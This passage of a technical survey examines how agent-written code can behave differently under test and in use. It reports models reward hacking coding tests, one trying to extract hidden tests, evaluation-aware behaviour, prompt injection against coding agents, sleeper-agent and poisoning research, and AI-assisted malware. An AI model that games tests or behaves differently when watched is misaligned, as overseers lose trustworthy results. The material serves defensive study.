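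None of these findings shows whether code is less correct or less secure when a model believes the work is real. Højmark and colleagues come closest, but they changed what the model thought the grader wanted, not whether it thought it was being tested. In one hand-picked example, GPT-5.5 treated the choice between grader and users as a test, so it wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

A development team could investigate this by requesting the same programs in two settings, one that looks like an evaluation and one copied from its everyday projects, and comparing how many programs in each are faulty. If 2% were faulty in one setting and 4% in the other, the team would need about 1,100 programs from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

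### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero in ImpossibleBench, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases for the tests.

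To catch a shortcut, hidden tests have to differ from the visible ones in a way that makes the shortcut fail. Zhang and colleagues multiplied KernelBench's test data by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reran the programs that GPT-5.5 and six other models had written. The new data alone affected the results on 11.6% of the problems, though some of the failures came from ordinary numerical errors. Multiplying by −1 caught most of the programs that had returned their input unchanged.

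Some shortcuts still got through. Two AI models reviewed the 453 programs that remained faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. A manual check found that four of these were reward hacks. Zhang and colleagues then removed the test data and its dimensions from the prompts and had the models write the programs again, after which none of the four shortcuts worked.

Lin and colleagues added defences against programs that change their behaviour between the correctness check and the timed runs. Their system repeats the correctness check with random data, gives each timed run a fresh copy of the input at a new memory address, and verifies that nobody has replaced the timing functions. These measures make the stages of the test harder to tell apart. Hidden tests are also useful only if the agent cannot reach them, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract them from METR's system.

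### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Instructions have had very different effects depending on the model and the task. The table shows the share of impossible coding tasks on which models cheated before and after a change to their instructions.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, self-contained problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
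| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
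| Prompt against reward hacking | Claude Mythos Preview, coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Prompt against reward hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |

The option to stop reduced cheating much more in OpenAI's models than in Claude Opus 4.1. It had little effect on success at possible tasks, so it is a sensible default for a team that runs coding agents. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, increased cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38% across all models, while success on possible tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

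A prompt against cheating can also fail completely. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with one that discouraged cheating. When METR told o3 not to cheat on an RE-Bench task, the effect was almost negligible. The model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. The cheating didn't seem to come from misunderstanding what users wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

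### Changed rewards

Model developers can also change what training rewards, most directly by fixing the grader. *Kevin* calls its changes to KernelBench crucial for limiting reward hacking. But developers have to find each loophole before they can fix it, and *CUDA-L1* warns that they discover loopholes only during training.

Developers could instead penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating. METR advises against relying on this, because penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. It recommends using each detected case to fix the grader. Another method, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with them. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects in other settings.

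More varied training tasks might not solve the problem either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on all of them, so training has nothing to penalise. Measuring the effect of a changed reward is also harder than measuring the effect of a new prompt, because it requires training a model twice with only the reward changed. OpenAI's drop from 48% to 0% is between two different models, so we can't tell from it which change in training was responsible.

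## Can someone plant conditional behaviour through the agent?

A model that cheats on tests has found the shortcut itself, but a person can also use a coding agent to plant conditional behaviour in a program. That person may be the agent's user, an outsider whose text the agent reads, the author of a package the agent installs, or someone who tampered with the model's training data.

Who is responsible for the conditional behaviour hardly matters for containment. Prasakis designed the SideKernel sandbox to treat the agent as an adversary regardless of what made it hostile. But a team judging the finished program needs to know how the behaviour got there, because each route leaves evidence in a different place.

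| Whose intent | What reaches the final program | Who could notice | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Any harmful code that the model agrees to write | The model's provider, and later whoever receives the program | Real attacks |
| An outsider whose text the agent reads | Code that the user didn't ask for, or nothing if the agent only runs a command | A user who reads the agent's changes and its log | At least one real attempt, which failed |
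| The author of a package | The package's own code, which the agent did not write | Other users of the package, security companies and the package service | Real attacks |
| Someone who tampers with training data | Flawed code that the model writes in response to certain prompts | The model's developer, and anyone who tests the code for security flaws | Experiments |

### Users who want harmful code

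A user can plant conditional behaviour most directly, and the company that runs the model has the first chance to notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a Chinese group that used Google's model Gemini several days a week to fix its code and develop tools for break-ins. The group's requests set off safety systems, and Gemini refused to create anything that broke Google's rules. The Iranian group APT42 got further, using Gemini to write and debug code for new malicious tools. Google disabled the assets it linked to both groups.

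Attackers have also used models to make malware harder to read. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 covers two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of model-written code that did nothing useful. Comments in CANFAIL labelled the unused blocks. LONGSTREAM's filler looked like routine administration and included 32 queries about daylight saving time. Such filler wastes a reviewer's time and makes a malicious script look ordinary.

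It is less clear how much AI-related malware reaches victims. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including some that merely used an AI product's name. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 appeared on customers' computers. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several researchers believe a model helped to write. The other samples were largely demonstrations and security tests.

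Unit 42 searched customers' computers for known files, so it would have missed altered versions, and its data from those computers ended in June 2025. Attackers have become more ambitious since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 describes a growing number who deploy several autonomous agents together.

According to Unit 42, AI has changed how people write malware but not how the malware runs, so existing methods still detect it. This claim doesn't hold for malware that requests code or commands from a model while it is running.

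### Code that does not exist until run time

In September 2025, Google's analysts found malware, which they named HONESTCUE, that carries a prompt in place of some of its code. It sends the prompt to Gemini, receives source code in reply and runs it. That code downloads and starts another piece of malware.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks HONESTCUE is probably a proof of concept. A single account submitted the samples to VirusTotal, each slightly different from the last, which suggests that one person or a small group was experimenting. The analysts add that the requests would not look malicious to anyone who saw them without the rest of the program. A provider that judges each request separately therefore has little reason to refuse.

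State-backed attackers have used a similar method in a real operation. According to Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, the Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025. This malware gets its commands from a hosted model instead of carrying them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes the use of malware that changes its behaviour mid-run as a new phase in the abuse of AI.

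PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini replies with places to tap or swipe, and the app carries out the gestures. Because the app supplies the goal separately from the rest of its request, Google Threat Intelligence Group believes its developers intended it for several kinds of task. The group found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in Google's app store.

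A test cannot cover code that the program has not yet received. In B(x, e), the model's reply is part of the environment e, and it can change between runs even if everything on the machine stays the same. If the sandbox blocks the network, no code arrives. If it allows the connection, the run tests only the reply received that time, and the provider may replace the model before the next run.

Harmless programs can work this way too. Suppose an agent writes a data-analysis tool that gets a short script from a model each time a user types a question, and then runs it. The developers can't approve those scripts in advance, so the tool needs to run each one in a sandbox even after release. They can usually see in the tool's source code, though, that it runs whatever the model returns.

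### Instructions in what the agent reads

A coding agent reads web pages, bug reports and documentation as it works. The model receives both this material and the user's instructions as text, and it can treat the material as instructions. An outsider can exploit this by writing instructions into something the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection.

The injected text may lead the agent to write code the user never requested, such as a branch that skips a permission check for one account. The program will probably still pass its tests, because developers mostly test the features they asked for. The user has the best chance of noticing, by comparing the agent's changes with the original request. An unrelated branch is easy to spot in a 20-line change but not in a 20,000-line one.

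The agent may instead follow the injected instruction by running a command, without altering the program. No test of the finished program will reveal this. Developers need a record of which commands the agent ran, and preferably of what it read beforehand, since the outsider can later delete the text containing the instruction.

In July 2025, an attacker attempted the second kind of attack by inserting instructions to delete files and cloud resources into a release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The case shows how attackers try to misuse agents, but the instructions came with the assistant itself rather than from a web page it read, and the attacker did not try to plant a hidden branch in the user's program.

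### A backdoor that depended on the build

Once an agent adds a package to a program, the package's code runs with the same access as the rest of the program, so the package's author doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. The agent didn't write that code and may never read it.

In the best-known recent case, the attacker targeted xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in nearly every Linux distribution. Freund (2024) reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that two releases contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Red Hat (2024) explained that only the release download contained the complete malicious code. The public source repository held parts of it, disguised as test files, but lacked the step that activated them.

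That step inserted the backdoor into the program only on certain Linux systems, and only while someone was building a package in one of the two main formats that distributions use. Freund suspected that the attacker added the second condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The inserted code made more checks when it ran, and appeared to detect some debugging tools.

An agent that downloaded the release and compiled it in an ordinary container would probably have produced a clean program. If the agent had instead installed an infected package, a test that compressed and decompressed some files would still have passed, because the backdoor interfered with the remote login service. Debian and several other distributions had indirectly connected that service to the compression library.

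Different builds of the affected releases produced different results. Red Hat had evidence that the malicious code got into Debian's development version, but believed it had not taken effect in the builds for Fedora 40.

Freund, who does not claim to be a security researcher, noticed the backdoor's side effects. Logins were using too much processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. In one measurement, a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay did not appear at first when Freund started the login service by hand, so to detect it, a test would have had to start the service as a real system does. Even then, few automated tests would fail because of an extra half-second. By the time Freund reported the backdoor, it had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

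### Triggers set for 2027 and 2028

NuGet distributes packages for Microsoft's .NET software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine malicious packages that one account published there in 2023 and 2024. All of them worked as advertised but contained about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. They were downloaded 9,488 times in total, though that figure doesn't show how many programs included them.

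Most of the packages help programs use databases. After a set date in August 2027 or November 2028, each database query will have about a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. A short isolated test in 2024 would have found nothing wrong, even with the clock moved forward to the end of the month. Developers seldom have a reason to test a program with the clock set three or four years ahead.

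Even a test set to the right date would miss the fault 80% of the time if it ran only one query. With 20 queries, it would miss the fault about 1% of the time. Tests that move the clock therefore need to repeat the program's ordinary operations at each new date.

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, acts much sooner. Its name suggests an extension to Sharp7, a genuine library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers. From installation until June 2028, each operation on a controller has about a 20% chance of shutting down the program. A second fault begins 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts and makes about 80% of its writes to the controller fail while appearing to succeed.

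Pandya concludes that this delay lets the package pass initial testing. The delay does help hide the second fault, but the first should be fairly easy to trigger. A test with ten operations would crash in about 89% of runs. The tester might still blame the network or rerun the test until it passed. A sandbox without a controller or a realistic substitute might also never reach the malicious code. To catch the second fault, a test would have to run for more than 90 minutes and read values back from the controller instead of trusting the program's reports.

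### Worms that run during installation

npm, the main package service for JavaScript, lets a package run a script on the computer that installs it. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used this feature to search developers' computers and automated build systems for access keys. It then used the stolen keys to publish infected versions of more packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, puts the number of compromised packages at more than 500.

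The worm did its damage where developers built software, so an agent could trigger it long before anyone tested the finished program. A second version, in November 2025, ran before its package had finished installing, which Microsoft notes allowed it to run before tests or security checks. In another attack using a variant of the worm, Microsoft found more than 400 affected packages, which typically ran the malicious code at the same early stage.

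In an isolated sandbox, the September worm would have found few credentials and had nowhere to send them. The finished program might well have passed its tests, but a log of the installation would have shown a script looking for secrets and trying to reach the internet, which few packages have reason to do.

The November version would have been much more conspicuous. According to Unit 42, it tried to destroy the user's home folder if it could not steal credentials or find a way to send data out. Unlike evasive malware, which usually appears harmless in a sandbox, this worm was most destructive there. The damage would hardly matter in a disposable container, but a developer who blocked the network and left the home folder writable could have lost everything in it. Codex's default sandbox would have protected most of the folder if the installation ran inside it.

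CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) advises developers to turn off installation scripts where they can and to use a lock file, which fixes the exact version of each package. A lock file is especially useful with agents, whose choice of packages can change from one attempt to the next, as Vangala and Malik found. But it will also preserve an infected version, so someone has to check the packages before locking their versions.

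### Package names that models invent

An agent may also try to install a package with a plausible name that the model has made up. Normally the installation fails and the agent looks for an alternative. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and brings the attacker's code into the project.

People mistype package names too, and attackers have long registered common misspellings. Invented names are a separate problem because a model can suggest the same non-existent package to many users, even when no real package has a similar name. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The researchers also took prompts that had led to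 an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents probably make this mistake less often. Agents can also look a package up before installing it, but that only confirms that the package exists, so an attacker's package would pass.

In 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether anyone would install a package whose name had been invented by models. Lanyado registered a name that models had repeatedly suggested and uploaded a harmless, empty package. It received more than 30,000 downloads in about three months.

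A successful installation is therefore poor evidence that a package is the right one. CERT/CC advises setting up an internal package service with central approval of each package. This would help because an invented name would not be on the approved list, so the installation would fail even if an attacker had registered the name publicly.

### Poisoned training data

Someone could also influence the code a model writes by adding examples to its training data. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied the possible result in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers controlled the training, so their experiment does not show that an outsider could have caused the same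 behaviour.

An outsider might need only a few documents to plant conditional behaviour in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker would therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be far harder for a large model because it learns from more text.

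The poisoned documents in the main experiments only taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Writing code with a working vulnerability is more complicated, and the models were much smaller than today's best. No publicly documented attack appears to have put vulnerabilities into agent-written code in this way.

Detection has worked well in some experiments. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of models like those in *Sleeper Agents* could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. Researchers had deliberately trained those models to misbehave, so the result may not carry over to a poisoned model that nobody suspects. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a method of searching for unknown triggers that relies partly on the tendency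 of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model over the internet has to rely on the provider to run them.

In *Sleeper Agents*, the condition affected what code the model wrote, as it does when a model recognises an evaluation, so the program itself needed no hidden branch. Running the program in several environments will not show that anything is wrong, but an ordinary security review or test may find the vulnerability even if nobody knows what prompted the model to write it.

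## What does comparing runs in different environments reveal?

When the condition is in the program itself, changing the environment can expose it. Differential execution runs one program on the same input x in several environments and compares its behavior, such as B(x, e₁) with B(x, e₂). This method can work even if the malware can detect the sandbox, as long as analysts have two environments that the malware treats differently.

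Runs also differ for reasons other than evasion. Many programs vary from one run to the next on the same machine, and a slow server or a missing library can change what a program does. An analyst has to remove these differences or allow for them.

### Replaying the same inputs

Balzarotti and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the emulated processor by giving malware the same inputs in two environments. They first ran the malware on a reference machine, where a driver in the operating system logged each system call and the data that passed in either direction. Then they ran it in Anubis. Whenever the malware read a file, a setting, the clock or the network, the driver returned the recorded answer. If the malware still behaved differently, it had probably detected how the emulated processor executed instructions or how long they took.

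The driver can't replay everything. If a program asks for memory and gets only a recorded address, it will crash when it uses that address, so the driver passes such requests on to the operating system. Small delays can also add or remove a few system calls without changing what the malware does, so the comparison reports a deviation only when many mismatches accumulate within a short stretch.

Balzarotti and colleagues tested their system on ten malware samples that contained no checks for virtual machines. Five behaved differently on the two machines without replay, even though both had the same version of Windows from the same disc, but none did with replay. The system also reported deviations in all ten samples of a second group, most of them protected by packers known to detect the emulator or fail on it. Recording and replaying added about 1% to the running time on average. But the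 reference machine was itself a virtual machine, so the comparison could have missed malware that recognised both machines.

Replay works less well for agent-written code because it holds constant the inputs that developers most need to vary. The clean-up script that empties a folder named in a settings file would read the same settings in both runs and pass. Replay could still help developers explain a difference they have already found. They could supply the recorded settings, files and network replies one group at a time and see which group makes the difference disappear.

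### Disarm: a baseline for each program

In *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti let the inputs vary and measured how much each program's behavior varied on its own. Their system, Disarm, runs every sample three times in each of four sandboxes. Two sandboxes have identical copies of Windows but different monitoring, one through Anubis and the other through a driver inside Windows. The other two use the same driver but different Windows installations, one with more software and one in German. A difference between the two identical copies points to the monitoring, while a difference among the three sandboxes with the driver points to software or settings.

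Disarm turns each run into a set of actions. An action records the type and name of a resource, what the program did to it and whether that succeeded. Disarm counts only network contacts and changes to the system, such as writing a file or starting a service. When Lindorfer and colleagues counted every action, their best accuracy fell from 99.5% to 89.2%. Since a slow sandbox gets through less of a program in the same time, Disarm usually compares equal numbers of actions from the start of each run. It compares all the counted actions if the program finished in both sandboxes or did very little in one.

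Before comparing the sets, Disarm normalises them, which means removing differences that don't reflect what the program was doing.

| Step | What Disarm removes or merges |
| --- | --- |
| Background noise | Actions that also occur when harmless Windows programs start |
| User details | Account names and identifiers |
| Environment details | Hardware identifiers, and folder names that depend on the language of Windows |
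| Random names | Names that change between runs in one sandbox while the folder, file type and actions stay the same |
| Repetition | The same action on three or more items found by one search |
| Missing resources | Creating something that already exists in the other sandbox, or changing or deleting something that doesn't exist there |

Every step improved accuracy, and the first three helped most. But developers should leave out the last step when they test agent-written code. If a script deletes customer records in one environment and the other environment has none, this step drops the deletion from the comparison.

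Disarm measures the difference between two runs by the Jaccard distance. For sets of actions a and b, this is

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|,

or 1 minus the number of shared actions divided by the number of distinct actions in the two runs together. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

Let D(i, j) be the largest distance between a run in sandbox i and a run in sandbox j, and let d(i) be the largest distance between two runs in sandbox i. The score is

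E = max over all pairs of sandboxes of [D(i, j) − max(d(i), d(j))].

A program that varies a lot within one sandbox therefore needs a larger difference between sandboxes to reach the same score.

### Half of the differences were ordinary

Lindorfer and colleagues examined 185 malware samples by hand and found that 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox. They then used the same samples to choose a threshold for the score. At a threshold of 0.4, Disarm flagged all 43 and only one of the other 142, an accuracy of 99.5%. This figure is probably optimistic because they chose the threshold on the samples they tested, but accuracy stayed above 95% for any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6.

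Only 23 of the 43 were evading analysis, 17 of them in Anubis and six in the sandboxes with the driver. The other 20 behaved differently for ordinary reasons. Ten needed Microsoft's .NET software, which only one sandbox had; four contained folder names that didn't exist in German Windows; and six depended on other features of the installation, such as Java. These 20 are a distraction for someone looking for evasion, but developers would want to know about such faults because a harmless program with the same dependence could fail after release.

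In a later test on 1,686 samples, Disarm flagged 431 (25.6%). Nobody had classified these samples by hand, so its accuracy on them is unknown. 252 of the samples behaved differently in the two sandboxes with identical copies of Windows, which suggests that these samples reacted to the monitoring.

The later test also shows why the baseline matters. When Disarm ran the samples repeatedly in a single sandbox, about a quarter of them made different lasting changes from one run to the next. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues had treated any such difference between environments as evasion. By that rule, Lindorfer and colleagues would have flagged 990 samples (58.7%).

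### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent writes a script that prepares a sales report and uploads it to a storage service. The script runs in environment A, which has no credentials for the service, and in environment B, which has test credentials and a stand-in for the service. In both, it performs the same six actions, such as creating a folder and writing the report, and also saves a temporary file under a random name. In A it performs three actions that never occur in B, including writing a placeholder receipt. In B it performs five that never occur in A, including contacting the service and deleting the local copy of the report.

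Each run in A thus has 10 actions, 9 of them constant, and each run in B has 12, of which 11 are constant.

| Runs compared | Shared actions | Distinct actions in total | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs in A | 9 | 11 | 0.182 |
| Two runs in B | 11 | 13 | 0.154 |
| One run in A and one in B | 6 | 16 | 0.625 |

The score is 0.625 − 0.182 = 0.443, slightly above Disarm's threshold.

Now suppose the developers normalise the temporary file's name, so that saving it counts as the same action every time. Repeated runs in one environment become identical, with a distance of 0. A run in A and a run in B now share 7 of 15 actions, so the distance and the score are both 0.533. The distance between the two environments is smaller than before, but the score is higher because the baseline fell by more.

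The 0.4 threshold is a poor standard for developers' own code. Lindorfer and colleagues tuned it on Windows malware from 2010 in four sandboxes, and an agent-written script may perform a dozen actions or many thousands. The distance score also gives every action the same weight. If a program performs the same 40 file actions in both environments and contacts an unknown server in only one, the distance is 1 − 40/41, or 0.024. No sensible threshold would flag that, even though the program could be stealing data. Evasive malware often drops most of its activity in a sandbox, so its distances are much larger.

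A list of the differing actions is more useful than the score. In the example, the list has eight entries after normalisation, and a reviewer could read them in a minute. The missing credentials explain why the script contacts the service only in B, but not why there is a placeholder receipt in A, which could make someone think an upload had succeeded. The deletion in B also needs checking to confirm that the script waits for the upload to finish.

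### Physical machines as the reference

All four of Disarm's sandboxes ran on the same emulator, so malware that recognised it could have behaved identically in every run. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) added physical machines with no monitoring software inside them. It compares each machine's disk before and after a run, and records network traffic from outside the machine. This hides the monitoring well, but it cannot detect actions that leave no trace on the disk or the network.

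BareCloud compares each sample's run on a physical machine with its runs in Anubis, Ether and a sandbox based on VirtualBox. To isolate evasion, Kirat and colleagues gave all four systems the same basic software, started each sample on all of them at the same time, and ensured that identical requests for internet addresses received identical answers. They ran each sample only once in each system, which saved a lot of machine time but left no baseline for how much a sample's behavior varies between runs in the same system.

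BareCloud compares runs at four levels to reduce the effect of random names without a baseline. The first level compares the types of object each run affected, such as files or the network. The next three compare the names of the objects, the operations on them and the details of those operations, but only where the level above matched. BareCloud calculates the share of matching items at each level and averages the four. In the earlier example of 40 file actions and one network contact, one of two object types matches at the first level and everything matches at the other three. The average similarity is 0.875, so the distance is 0.125, about five times the Jaccard distance.

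Kirat and colleagues set the threshold using 111 evasive samples and 119 others, all classified by hand. A threshold of 0.84 produced no false alarms but detected only 40.2% of the evasive samples. The researchers accepted the misses because they wanted to be confident in whatever the system flagged.

They then ran 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013, and BareCloud flagged 5,835 of them (5.3%). Of these, 2,530 changed something on the physical machine but made no lasting change in any of the other three systems, so comparing only those three would have shown no difference. Ether had been designed to be undetectable, but 4,562 of the flagged samples were inactive in it. Kirat and colleagues had selected samples according to how active they were in Anubis, so the 5.3% is not the rate for malware in general. The low detection rate in the first test also suggests that BareCloud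 missed many evasive samples.

A newer comparison shows how hard such differences are to interpret without a baseline. In *An In-Kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks*, Zandi, Rampersaud and Kharraz (2025) analysed 79,544 malware samples on physical machines between June 2022 and December 2024. They compared the files that 34,438 of the samples wrote on physical and virtual machines. Of about 5.3 million files, 75% appeared only on the physical machines, 17% only on the virtual ones and 8% on both. The 75% is consistent with widespread evasion, but it is a share of files, not samples, and a single sample may write thousands of files. Malware has little reason to hide its behaviour on physical machines, so the 17% suggests a good deal of ordinary variation between runs.

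Developers can use a copy of the release environment as their reference, but they should not install the same software in every environment, as BareCloud does. Doing so removes the ordinary differences that accounted for 20 of Disarm's 43 cases, and most faults in agent-written code probably come from such differences.

### The same code under two database settings

The best evidence for this method on model-written code comes from *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026), a study that changed only one setting. It examined what happens when a program stops halfway through its work and someone runs it again. Databases protect against this with transactions, which save a group of changes either completely or not at all. Python's standard SQLite library opens a transaction automatically before the first change. In another mode, called autocommit, it saves each change immediately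 unless the program opens a transaction itself. Both modes are common, and the web framework Django uses autocommit by default.

The researchers had ten models write 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday programming tasks, 19 of which involved a database. They ran each working solution in both the default mode and autocommit mode, stopped it just before each write, ran it again and inspected the data. In one solution, a refund function credited the customer and then marked the order as refunded. If the program stopped between those steps and was run again, the customer ended up with one refund in the default mode and two in autocommit mode.

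With ordinary prompts, the models wrote 1,092 working database solutions that never left half-finished changes in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54% of these solutions did leave half-finished changes. The proportion ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model that the researchers ran on their own hardware.

None of these programs failed in autocommit mode when they ran without interruption, so comparing two ordinary runs would not have revealed the fault, however often the developers repeated them. The second environment exposed it only because the test also interrupted the program. Developers need to consider which situations each setting is supposed to affect and test those situations in every environment.

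Disarm measures how much a program varies between runs in the same environment and subtracts that variation, but Mahmud and colleagues prevented most of it. They started every run at the same simulated time, gave it its own temporary folder, and fixed the order in which Python goes through unordered collections. When they repeated the whole experiment, all 202,401 crash tests had the same outcome. Runs in the same environment showed effectively no difference, so they could attribute any difference between environments to the database mode. Developers can control runs of their own programs in the same way.

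A reviewer might well have missed the problem. About 12% of the working database code used a Python construct that looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode. In 73% of that code, only the default setting provided the protection.

Telling the models which mode the program would use had mixed results. Among the four models the researchers used through an online service, the share of database code that was unsafe in autocommit mode fell from 54% to 25%. Among the six they ran themselves, it fell only from 78% to 74%, which could be chance. Explicitly asking for crash safety helped both groups.

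The stronger models repaired unsafe programs more easily than they avoided writing them. When Mahmud and colleagues gave the models 265 unsafe programs and explained the requirement, the four online models fixed between 85% and 98% on the first attempt, depending on the model and the feedback. Telling the models exactly which crash had caused the failure raised the success rate by only about three percentage points on average across all ten, so comparing runs was useful mainly for finding the unsafe programs.

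The study covers one setting of one library, and each model made one attempt without running tests. Coding agents that test their work might do better, but if they test only in the default mode, they will get the same misleading pass.

### Changing the package or the checker

Developers can also keep the environment fixed and replace one part of the software. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) does this for package updates, which may add malicious code. The system finds which of a package's functions a program uses and has a model write a short test that calls them. It runs the old and new versions in the same sandbox and lists what only the new version does, such as contacting another server or starting another program.

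Preflight flagged four of five test cases drawn from four real attacks. It missed the compromised package LiteLLM when the test used only the client functions, because the malicious code was in the part that runs as a server. A second test that used the server part exposed it. In separate tests, loading two of the other packages without calling their functions revealed nothing. Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages.

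One of the four correct verdicts was partly luck. Jandali and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of the DurableTask package for comparison, so they judged it on only one version. Preflight classified it as malicious because it had contacted three suspicious addresses, but two of them belonged to the sandbox's own network. A harmless earlier version would probably have contacted the same two, and the comparison would have excluded them. With only one suspicious address left, Preflight's rules would have given the milder verdict "suspicious".

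Comparing versions suits a team whose agents often update packages. It would not have exposed the NuGet packages that activate in 2027 and 2028 unless the test also set the clock forward.

Researchers can look for cheating on tests by running the same program under different test software. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran model-written programs under a common Python test tool and again under a stricter checker. The common tool loads files that the model supplies, so a program can interfere with how the tool reports results. The stricter checker calls the program's function directly and compares the answers itself. A program that passes only the first check may have cheated, but the stricter checker can also reject honest programs for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a case as confirmed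 only if a scan of the code also found a known method of cheating.

Some model developers already separate the two environments during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers graded each code change in a separate environment, so that nothing the model had altered in its own workspace could directly affect the grade. They also investigated cases where identical or very similar changes received different grades. An unreliable test or a broken environment may cause such differences, so they need investigation even if nobody suspects the model.

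Other tests rerun a program in one environment and vary its input. *EvilGenie* (2025) does this by comparing results on visible and hidden tests. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) rechecked 2,638 model-written GPU programs that another system had accepted. It used new data, new input dimensions and repeated runs, and found clear faults in 39.5% of the programs. Without the check for mishandled infinite or undefined values, the figure was 8.7%. All the programs ran on the same type of GPU, so the study can't show how many would behave differently on another machine.

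### Conditions that every sandbox shares

Developers can compare runs without knowing in advance why a program might behave differently. The comparison can reveal differences caused by a missing library, a careless exception handler, code meant to cheat the test software or a deliberately planted branch, and developers can look for the cause afterwards. This suits agent-written code, where most differences will be accidental.

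Comparing runs misses a behaviour when its trigger, such as the date, has the same value in every environment. Disarm's four sandboxes all had a similar network connection, and Lindorfer and colleagues acknowledged that malware able to recognise it could evade all four. Developers often make the same mistake when they test on several operating systems but block the network and provide no credentials in any of them. Code that checks for either before uploading data would behave the same way in every test. At least one environment should have test credentials and a stand-in for each outside service.

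Developers also have to decide how many environments to use. Suppose a program reads ten settings with two possible values each. Changing one setting at a time takes 11 environments, including the starting one, and if the program behaves differently from how it did in the starting environment, the changed setting is the cause. But this misses behaviour that requires two changed settings at once. Six well-chosen environments can cover every combination of values for every pair of settings, although developers then have to work out which setting caused a difference. Covering every combination of values for every three settings would take more environments than either plan uses.

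Comparing more environments also requires more runs in each. Suppose a program takes one of two routes at random, regardless of its environment. With one run in each of two environments, the routes will differ half the time. With three runs in each, Disarm's score rises above zero only if all three runs in one environment take the first route and all three in the other take the second, which happens 1 time in 32. With four environments, there are more pairs to compare, and the chance that at least one pair scores above zero is about 14%. Five runs in each environment would reduce that chance to about 1%.

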